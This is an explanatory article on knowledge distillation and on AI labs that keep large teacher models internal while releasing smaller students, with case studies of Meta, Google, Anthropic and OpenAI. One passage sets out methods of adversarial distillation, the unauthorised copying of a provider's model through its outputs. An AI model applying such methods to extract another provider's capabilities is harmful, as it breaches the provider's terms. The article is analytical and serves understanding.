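# Large teacher models held back while smaller distilled models are released

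## What does it mean to hold back a teacher model?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student usually has fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), so it costs less to run and answers faster. Developers have used distillation for about a decade to shrink their own models, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon now offer it as a service, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*.

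A lab holds back a teacher model when it trains a large teacher and a small student, keeps the teacher for internal use, and releases only the student to the public. The large model is then a withheld teacher and the small one a released student. Outsiders cannot use or test the teacher, and often they cannot even confirm that it exists. They can use the student, though, and a competitor can train another model on its answers. Some of the teacher's ability may therefore reach models whose developers never had access to the teacher. How much reaches them depends partly on the kind of signal used to train one model from another.

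### Soft targets

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. To generate text, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. Ordinary training uses existing text and adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. That token is called a hard target because training treats it as right and all other tokens as equally wrong.

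*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and proposed a richer training target. A trained network gives some wrong answers far more probability than others, and these ratios carry information about how it generalises. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained a small network to match the large one's whole probability distribution, known as its soft targets. They worked on image and speech recognition, but the method applies directly to language models, because predicting the next token is also a choice among fixed classes.

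A confident teacher poses a difficulty, because its probabilities for wrong answers can be so close to zero that they hardly affect training. The remedy is a temperature $T$ in the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. Teacher and student both use the raised temperature during distillation, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. Where the correct answer is also available, the training loss mixes the two kinds of target:

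$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the student's, and $y$ is the correct answer. $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when $b$ puts its probability where $a$ does. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the soft and hard terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the hard target. The factor $T^2$ compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the effect of the soft term by roughly that amount.

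Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and a vocabulary of three tokens. Suppose the teacher's scores are 4, 2 and 0, $T$ is 2, and an untrained student gives each token a probability of one third. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of target pushes the student's scores up or down in the first training step, with the $T^2$ factor included.

| Token | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Push from hard target | Push from soft targets |
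|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.867 | 0.665 | +0.67 | +0.66 |
| Sydney | 0.117 | 0.245 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| purple | 0.016 | 0.090 | −0.33 | −0.49 |

Both targets raise "Canberra" by almost the same amount. The hard target pushes the two wrong answers down equally, while the soft targets push "purple" down nearly three times as hard as "Sydney". From this one example, the student learns that "Sydney" is the more sensible mistake. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the combined pushes are +0.66 for "Canberra", −0.19 for "Sydney" and −0.47 for "purple".

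Distillation can improve a small model considerably. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained the ordinary way, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The ordinary version had no protection against overfitting, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set, even though its only information about threes came from the probability of "3" that the teacher had assigned to images of other digits.

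### Teaching through text

In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a student that matched its teacher on whole sentences. In machine translation, there are far too many possible output sentences to sum over. Instead, they trained a teacher, ran it over the entire training set, and kept the best translation of each sentence that a search procedure could find. They then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. This last step uses only hard targets, not the teacher's probabilities.

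Keeping only the teacher's text appears to discard nearly all the information in its probabilities. In the German experiments, the one translation kept for each sentence held, on average, 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Yet between English and German, students trained on whole sentences did better than those trained on word-by-word soft targets, and between Thai and English they did about as well. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. Translation is a narrow task, so the result may not carry over to general-purpose models, but it is a reason not to assume that students learn poorly from text alone. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the same approach when it fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on text written by its reasoning model R1.

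In principle, text carries the same signal as soft targets, but with more noise. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab notes in *On-Policy Distillation* that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. In the Australian example, someone with access to the probabilities can read the 0.016 for "purple" in one pass, while someone who sees only text would need about 63 samples, on average, to see "purple" once.

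### Grading the student's own text

A student model trained only on text it didn't write gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In use, it continues from its own output, so one early error can lead it further and further from anything in its training data. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) instead had the student write text and the teacher score it token by token. Their students had 77 million to 800 million parameters, and their teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, this method, on-policy distillation, improved the students by 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the older distillation methods did, depending on the task.

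Thinking Machines Lab uses a simple version of the score. For each token that the student writes, the penalty is

$$\log q_{\text{student}}(\text{token}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})$$

The untrained student above would receive a penalty of 3.04 for writing "purple", a penalty of 1.04 for "Sydney", and a reward of 0.96 for "Canberra". Averaged over the student's own text, this quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The direction matters when the capacity gap is wide (the student is much smaller or weaker than the teacher). Forward KL, the usual choice in distillation, trains the student to cover everything the teacher might plausibly write. As a result, a small student can put probability on tokens the teacher would almost never choose. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on what the teacher rates highly,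 but makes its output less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the task.

The main alternative to on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. RL typically gives one score per attempt, however long the attempt is. Thinking Machines Lab compares RL to learning chess from wins and losses alone, training on the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster reach positions that a novice never sees, and on-policy distillation to having each of the learner's own moves graded. On-policy distillation can also need much less computing. In results that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it took a small model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition test using 1,800 hours of GPU time, while RL from a similar starting point reached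 67.6% using 17,920 hours.

### Synthetic data, filtering and rewards

A large model can also influence a smaller one without being imitated directly. It can generate synthetic data, such as exercises with worked solutions, which overlaps with sequence-level distillation when the student trains on the answers. It can also select which existing examples the student trains on. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes using Llama models as judges to remove more than half of Llama 4 Maverick's fine-tuning data as too easy. (Maverick also learned from soft targets produced by Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that was still in training.) Or the large model can supply the reward in RL by grading the student's attempts. The student's training data then need not include any of the teacher's writing, which makes this influence hard to detect from outside.

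### Who has access to what

| Teaching signal | What comes out of the teacher | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Internals |
| Activation matching | Values from inside the network's layers | Internals |
| On-policy distillation | Probability of each token that the student wrote | Internals, or an interface that reports probabilities |
| Sequence-level distillation | Finished text | Text |
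| Synthetic data | Exercises, solutions, documents | Text |
| Filtering and rewards | Verdicts and scores | Text |

A developer working on its own models can use every row, but an outsider normally has only the last three. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, for instance, lists log probabilities as unsupported. Even where an interface reports probabilities, the two models may split text into tokens differently, so the outsider must first align the two schemes. Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) addresses this problem.

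An outsider with only text access to a strong model can do more than train a weaker one on its answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several methods in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation, the systematic and unauthorised use of a provider's model outputs to train another model. The outsider can ask the strong model to criticise and improve the weaker model's reasoning, or to explain in detail how it grades an answer. In a more elaborate method, the outsider gives both models the same prompts, trains a third model to tell their answers apart, and then trains the weaker model until the third can no longer do so. This recovers some of the benefit of on-policy distillation, since the weaker model gets feedback on its own writing, but the feedback is much coarser than a probability for every token.

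The text that outsiders see is also incomplete. Current models usually work through a hard problem before answering, and the record of this work, called the reasoning trace, is valuable training material because it contains the steps as well as the result. Providers mostly withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the AI company's developer documentation, explains that customers receive either a summary written by a different model or nothing. No setting returns the raw trace, and Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with optional summaries and no raw reasoning. In a sample response on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer pays for but cannot read. The lab itself can still train a student model on complete traces.

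### Two steps from the teacher to a rival

These differences in access matter because the teacher's ability has to pass through a chain:

withheld teacher → released student → student's outputs → rival model

The first step, from teacher to student, happens inside the lab. The lab chooses the method, can run the teacher as often as its computing budget allows, and can use soft targets, full traces and grading together. In the second step, another organisation trains a rival model partly on the student's outputs. That organisation has to pay for its queries or disguise them, gets back mostly finished answers, and never queries the teacher. If the student failed to learn some ability, the rival can't learn it from the student's answers, however many there are, though it may develop the same ability through the rest of its training.

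The chain applies only where a developer has withheld a teacher, and other cases are easily mistaken for this one. An unreleased model may not be a teacher at all. It may be unfinished, or its developer may consider it too dangerous for general use, which is why Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A technical report that mentions "distillation" doesn't necessarily mean there is a larger, unreleased teacher either. Hugging Face observes that the teachers in many 2026 training recipes are the same size as the student. In these recipes, the lab uses RL to specialise copies of one base model in fields such as mathematics or coding, then merges them into a single model.

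A public version of a model with added safeguards is not a student either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the widely available Fable and the restricted Mythos as "the same underlying model", with stronger protections on Fable. The difference matters in practice to a rival because, whenever the safeguards allow a request, the large model itself answers and the first step of the chain disappears.

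## Which labs have confirmed an unreleased teacher?

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest confirmed case. Meta named a large teacher, explained how it used that teacher to train a smaller public model, and never released the teacher. Other labs have confirmed distillation, but their teachers were public, unnamed, or no larger than the student.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs.

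| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Free to download |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Free to download |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | Still training |

Meta called Behemoth its most powerful model yet and reported that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta credited distillation from Behemoth for the quality of both smaller models, Scout and Maverick, but its technical explanation covers only Maverick, so the evidence for Scout is thinner. Meta "codistilled" Maverick during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict tokens from a huge body of data. In codistillation, the student learns from a teacher that is still being trained.

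Maverick's training loss combined soft targets from Behemoth with hard targets from the data, as in Hinton and colleagues' method. The difference is that the balance between them changed as training went on. Leaving out the temperature, a loss of this kind has the form

$$L_t = \alpha_t\,H(p, q) + (1-\alpha_t)\,H(y, q)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight on the soft targets at point $t$ in training. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, a weight of 0.9 pushes "purple" down nearly two and a half times as hard as "Sydney". A weight of 0.1 pushes it down only about 10% harder, so the student learns little about which mistake is more sensible. Meta did not explain how it set the weight.

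*Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news summary of the release, lists the distillation details as undisclosed. One plausible reason to vary the weight on the teacher's probabilities is that they are less reliable early on, when the teacher is only partly trained, while the hard targets are equally good throughout.

Codistillation also saved a lot of computing. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Running Behemoth would therefore take about 576 billion operations per token, and training Maverick about 102 billion. If Meta had run Behemoth separately to produce soft targets, that would have taken more than five times as much computing as the rest of Maverick's pretraining. But Behemoth already had to predict each token during its own training, so Meta could use those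 predictions to teach Maverick. Meta needed extra Behemoth passes only for data it added to Maverick's training.

### Why Meta never released Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta said it had not released Behemoth because the model was still training. Nusca (2025) notes in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta never publicly committed to a release date. Later events are known mainly from newspaper reports citing unnamed sources.

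Meta had planned to launch Behemoth at its developer conference that April, then postponed it to June, and then to the autumn or later, according to Crouse (2025) in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. News of the delays came from a Wall Street Journal report in May. According to Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025), the Journal's explanation was that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a public release.

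By July, unfinished training no longer explained why Behemoth was unreleased. The New York Times, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, reported that Meta had finished training the model but delayed its release because of poor internal performance. Teams stopped running new tests on it after Meta announced a new superintelligence lab. Senior members of that lab had discussed dropping Behemoth and developing a closed model, one whose weights outsiders can't download. In August, the Times reported that the team under Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Meta released no open model for more than a year after Llama 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

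Meta seems much more likely to have held back its teacher because the model was disappointing than because it wanted to keep it private. Meta advertised the model, planned a launch and then stopped testing it once training was complete, which a lab that wanted a private teacher would have little reason to do. Such a lab would probably also have kept using the teacher, but Meta's next open model learned from a different one.

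Talk of moving to closed models began while Behemoth was still unreleased, so a change of policy may be part of why Meta did not release it. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, also quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically". But the same spokesperson said that Meta's position on open-source AI was unchanged. Neither the talk of closed models nor the quoted remark is evidence that Meta built Behemoth to be a private teacher.

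Behemoth reportedly improved too little on earlier models to be worth releasing, but it may still have been an effective teacher for a much smaller model. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" in Maverick from the codistillation, though it gave no scores for a version trained without Behemoth.

### Teachers that the public can use

Meta released its next open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. The model's documentation page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model "distilled from Muse Spark" and generally less capable than its teacher. According to Meta's description, as reproduced by IT-Online, Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) in pretraining, and the final stage combined on-policy distillation with RL and fine-tuning on examples.

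Muse Spark, however, was not a withheld teacher. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* observes that developers could already send it requests through Meta's API. Meta kept the weights private, but a competitor could still collect answers directly from the teacher instead of the student. Meta also planned to open the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*.

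DeepSeek went further and released the weights of its teacher, the reasoning model R1, along with six students, the smallest of which can run on a laptop, according to *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it*. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1, read its full reasoning traces and compute the probability it assigns to any token. Outsiders can therefore train students from R1 in nearly all the ways DeepSeek can.

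The French company Mistral also identified its teachers. For Ministral 3, a family of small models, it used Mistral Small 3.1 in pretraining and Mistral Medium 3.1 in later training, both of which were already available to customers. *Ministral 3* (2026) also compares two unreleased teachers, both internal versions of Mistral Medium 3. One was fine-tuned only on examples, and the other, which was also trained on human preferences, was the better teacher. Both were variants of a commercial product, so they don't suggest that Mistral held back a stronger model.

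### Google's unnamed teachers

Google has repeatedly confirmed that it distils its smaller models but has seldom named the teacher. An exception is its 2024 technical report on the Gemini 1.5 family, which identifies Gemini 1.5 Pro, a public model, as the teacher of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The record is less specific for the next generations. Google used distillation for the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but the passage on distillation doesn't name the teacher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public, is an obvious candidate, but a larger internal model would fit the description equally well. Gemini's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and storing the teacher's probability for every token at every position would take too much space, so Google keeps a sparse approximation with only $k$ entries per position. This still multiplies the storage needed by $k$,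 but Google considered the gain in quality worth it.

Google's Gemma models, which are small and have downloadable weights, follow a similar pattern:

- **Gemma 2:** The smaller models learned from the probabilities of "a large model used as a teacher", which the training section of *Gemma 2* (2024) does not name. Their loss used only soft targets, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ in the formula above.
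- **Gemma 3:** Google's report refers to "a large IT teacher", as Hugging Face quotes it. IT stands for instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests.
- **Gemma 4:** Google describes the training as similar to Gemma 3's in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), but its training sections neither mention distillation nor name a teacher. Hugging Face infers that Google used some distillation, which is reasonable but is not confirmation.

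Newer Flash models are even harder to classify. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Flash as "built off of the Gemini 3 Pro reasoning foundation", which could mean distillation or shared training methods or data. Even if Gemini 3 Pro was the teacher, it was public, so it would not count as an unreleased one.

Between May and September 2026, Google also issued or updated documentation for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no Pro model with any of those numbers; the most recent Pro is 3.1, from February. No unreleased teacher at Google is confirmed, and the company's reports are too vague to rule one out. An unreleased Pro model could have taught these Flash models, but so could Gemini 3.1 Pro or an early version of Gemini 4, or Google may have trained them some other way.

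Apple has also distilled models from a Gemini model, with Google's permission. In January 2026 it made a multi-year agreement to use Gemini as a basis for its own AI. When Apple presented the resulting models in June, its vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, called them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* emphasises that users of Apple's models never interact with Gemini itself. In that remark, Subramanya did not say which Gemini model was the teacher or whether Google had released it.

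### Specialists merged into one model

The most common unreleased teachers in 2026 reports are the specialist copies described earlier, which a lab trains separately and then merges into one model. Hugging Face explains that labs do this because, when one model is trained on a series of skills with RL, later stages tend to erode what it learned in earlier ones.

The merging usually works by on-policy distillation, with the specialist in the relevant field grading each of the student's answers. Several recent models use this method, with different numbers of teachers:

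- **Solar Open 2:** Twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each taught one student, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). They were too large to fit on the processors together, so the developers kept one loaded and swapped in the others as needed. Only one specialist graded each answer, so adding specialists did not add grading work.
- **Motif 3:** Seven specialists taught the student. The developers of *Motif 3* (2026) used only the teacher's probability for the token that the student had actually written, although their software could handle the full distribution.
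- **Beam:** There were two teachers, one for reasoning and carrying out tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Unlike Motif 3, the student in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) learned from each teacher's full distribution.
- **DeepSeek-V4:** DeepSeek reported more than ten teachers and also used full distributions, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

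These specialists count as withheld teachers if the lab never releases them, and a specialist may outperform the merged model in its own field. But they are usually the same size as the student, so the lab is usually not holding back a larger model. The lab also has an ordinary reason to release only the merged model, since most customers want one model that can do everything.

The table lists the cases in which a developer has confirmed the teaching.

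| Teacher | Student | Who confirmed it | Was the teacher ever public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Llama 4 Maverick; Scout in less detail | Meta | No |
| Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Meta | Yes, through an API |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Six smaller Qwen and Llama models | DeepSeek | Yes, including its weights |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and Medium 3.1 | Ministral 3 | Mistral | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | Yes |
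| Unnamed | Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller; Gemma 2 and 3 | Google | Unknown |
| Unspecified Gemini model | Apple's 2026 models | Apple | Unknown |
| Internal specialists | Solar Open 2, Motif 3, Beam, DeepSeek-V4 | Their developers | No known release |

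## How strong are the reports about Anthropic and OpenAI?

No known public statement identifies a withheld teacher at Anthropic or OpenAI. Claims about such teachers come mostly from outsiders and vary considerably in strength. A claim is strongest when the developer confirms it. It is weaker, but still sourced, when an analyst or reporter heard it from someone with inside knowledge. Other claims are inferences from public facts or guesses. The best-known claim, about Claude 3.5 Opus, is sourced at best, and Anthropic's chief executive has denied something very close to it.

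### The Claude 3.5 Opus report

Anthropic sells its models in tiers, with Haiku the smallest, Sonnet in the middle and Opus above them. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and many users expected a Claude 3.5 Opus to follow. Instead, on 22 October, it released an improved model that was also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users nicknamed the new version Sonnet 3.6.

Alberto Romero traces what happened next in *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, a January 2025 post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Within a week there were rumours that Anthropic had scrapped 3.5 Opus, or that the new Sonnet was a by-product of a failed attempt to train it. On 11 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the plan was still to have a 3.5 Opus, but gave no date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained the model, and that it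 did better on tests than the previous Opus, but not by as much as it should have given its size and cost.

The claim about teaching came on 11 December from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus, that it performed well, and that Anthropic then chose to use it internally. They wrote that Opus improved the new Sonnet by generating synthetic data and helping with reward modelling (scoring a model's attempts during RL), and that user data also contributed. Sonnet became much better while costing about as much to run as before, so they saw no economic case for releasing Opus as well.

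If this is right, 3.5 Opus was a withheld teacher, though it taught differently from Behemoth. Patel and colleagues describe only text and scores passing from Opus to Sonnet, and do not mention soft targets. Such a transfer is hard to detect from outside, so the report's credibility depends almost entirely on how they knew about it.

The article states the claim as fact and gives no source, document or measurement for it. It describes two specific uses, which suggests inside information, so "sourced" seems a fairer grade than "inferred", but the claim is a weak example of that grade. The existence of 3.5 Opus is better supported because Bloomberg reported it separately. Patel and colleagues wrote that the model had improved as much as its scale predicted, while Bloomberg described a disappointment. The model could have taught Sonnet in either case.

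Many people have since repeated the claim, which can make it look better supported than it is. Romero, for instance, credits Patel's team with uncovering the link between the two models and builds on their report without adding a second source. Anthropic never released 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic keeping 3.5 Opus as a teacher, but also with it dropping a disappointing model.

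### What Amodei denied

In late January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, contrary to rumours, 3.5 Sonnet's training had not "in any way" involved a larger or more expensive model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted this as a denial that Sonnet had learned from synthetic data written by Opus 3.5, but Amodei did not mention Opus. Whether he contradicted SemiAnalysis depends on what kind of help he was ruling out, and for which model.

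The denial is broad about the kind of help it rules out. It covers both uses that Patel and colleagues described, because generating training data and scoring attempts are both ways of being involved in training. Read literally, it even rules out help from Claude 3 Opus, the presumably larger model that Anthropic had released in March 2024.

It is less clear which model Amodei meant, because Anthropic gave the June and October versions of Sonnet the same name. He wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly between late January and late April 2024. Those dates fit the June version but not whatever extra training produced the October version. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which also points to June. The SemiAnalysis claim concerns only the October version, so both statements could be true if Amodei meant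 only the June one.

There are good reasons to doubt such a narrow reading, though. The rumours were about the October model, so a denial that left it out would have been misleading. Amodei also wrote that Sonnet was still ahead of DeepSeek-V3, released about a month earlier, on many tests, and most readers would assume he meant the Sonnet then on sale. He may have dated the model by its main training run and treated the October version as the same model with some additions.

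Amodei denied the rumour as part of an argument that DeepSeek's savings were less dramatic than people thought, because Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If a more expensive model had helped to train Sonnet, that figure would have left out part of the true cost. This explains why he brought up the rumour, and it also gave him an interest in denying it.

Still, Amodei was in a position to know, and his explicit statement under his own name deserves more weight than an assertion with no stated source. If he meant both versions of Sonnet, which seems the more natural reading, the teaching claim is probably wrong, but the dates he gave leave real doubt about whether he did.

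Amodei does not deny in the essay that a larger model existed. He wrote that AI companies use some of their chips to train larger models that are "not yet ready" or that take more than one attempt to get right. He was describing DeepSeek and American companies together, but the description matches Bloomberg's account of 3.5 Opus.

### OpenAI's o1 and the hidden GPT-5

The equivalent claims about OpenAI are arguments about the company's incentives. In January 2025, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made an influential argument that a model like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is worth more as a source of training data than as a product.

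According to this argument, such a model tackles a hard problem by writing a long reasoning trace with many false starts, and it sometimes reaches the right answer. The developer can then cut the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solutions. That model learns to go straight to results that its predecessor had to search for. It can then search for solutions to harder problems, and those solutions train the model after it. On this view, computing power used to serve customers can't be used to make the next model. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, and thought that outsiders might never see some of the models in between.

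Critics asked how the developer would know which answers to keep. A developer can check who won a chess game, whether a program passes its tests, or whether a calculation matches a known result, but has no such check for a proof in ordinary English or a summary of a book. If the developer can't recognise good answers, the next model may train on bad ones. Branwen conceded that the method might raise scores once and then stop helping, unless the gains spread well beyond the training tasks.

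The mechanism is sound for tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek had already shown that small models can learn from the reasoning text of a larger one, R1, which was also public. But the claim about OpenAI is inferred from incentives, which show only that OpenAI had a reason to hold models back. OpenAI mostly did not do so. It sold o1 and o1-pro, and it released o3, the next model in the series, in April 2025. It may well have used these models to train others, but customers could use them too. Branwen also cited the Claude 3.5 Opus story as an example of a lab keeping its large model private, so the argument is not independent support for that story.

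Romero went further in the same month. His hypothesis was that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it to teach smaller models. The Algorithmic Bridge post calls this "pure speculation" and says that no leak or insider rumour confirmed it. Three observations made it seem plausible:

- According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had done the same thing with 3.5 Opus.
- GPT-4o appeared to be much smaller than GPT-4, yet performed better.
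- The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's new model beat its existing ones, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it. Bloomberg had written almost the same about 3.5 Opus.

The Anthropic precedent was the main support, and Amodei's denial weakened it within weeks. The newspaper reports are evidence that large models were proving disappointing or expensive, but they do not show that those models were used to train smaller ones. The timing is also a problem. GPT-4o had been on sale since May 2024, so any teacher for its original version must have existed months before the reports about GPT-5.

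In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model that it had developed under the name Orion. It released GPT-5 that August, so Romero, who had called the hidden GPT-5 a guess, was wrong to suggest that the public might never get it. The Journal's report was probably about Orion. If so, the hypothesis was partly right, because OpenAI had a large unreleased model in January, though it released that model the following month. Later events gave little support to the part about teaching, since neither release revealed whether OpenAI had used Orion to train other models in the meantime.

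### Mythos, Opus and Fable

In 2026 Anthropic publicly described a model that it considered too dangerous for general release, while continuing to sell weaker ones. Unlike in the earlier debate, nobody had to guess whether the large model existed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff | |
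| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | Far ahead of Opus 4.6 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Everyone | Less broadly capable than Mythos Preview |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Everyone | Between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners | Anthropic's most capable model so far |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone | Same model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards |
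| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Everyone | Level with Fable 5 on many tests, but not stronger overall |

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of cybersecurity concerns. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic also said that its formal safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

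Anthropic's next steps fit that explanation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reports that Anthropic planned to use Opus 4.7 to test protections against cyberattacks, and hoped eventually to release Mythos-class models widely. It released one, Fable 5, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A lab whose main aim was to keep a teacher model private would have had little reason to sell access to a model of the same class so soon.

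Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 presents them as two configurations of a new model, with identical weights, so Fable 5 was not simply Mythos Preview with safeguards. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so if it helped to train Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8, it was a withheld teacher in the full sense. Mythos 5 would not be one in that sense even if it helped to train Opus 5, because Anthropic was by then selling the same weights as Fable.

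### Did Mythos teach Opus?

Anthropic doesn't name a teacher model in its descriptions of its training data, but one phrase looks like a clue. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 learned partly from "synthetic data generated by other models", and the same words appear in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Anthropic (2026) uses nearly the same words for the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models that followed in September and October.

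The phrase also appears in the system card for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had no stronger model that could have taught it, so "other models" can include older and weaker ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models early in its training. It also reports heavy internal use of Mythos Preview for "data generation" and treats training later models on its outputs as a possibility.

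Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos Preview generates data and that Opus models train on data from other models. The claim that Opus models trained on some of Mythos Preview's data is a reasonable inference from these two facts. The dates make it more plausible for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 launched only 51 days after the first internal release of Mythos Preview, so text from Mythos Preview could have contributed to the last stages of its training, but probably not to much of the pretraining, unless Anthropic had already been using unfinished versions. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so at least part of its training took place after Mythos Preview was in wide use inside the company.

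The YouTuber Nick Saraev noticed that Opus 4.7's test scores tended to fall about halfway between those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and proposed that Opus 4.7 was Mythos distilled into a smaller model and run on faster hardware. *Opus 4.7 Benchmarks* (2026), a summary of his video, gives the example of SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, close to the midpoint (about 64.2%) between Opus 4.6's 53.4% and Mythos Preview's roughly 75%.

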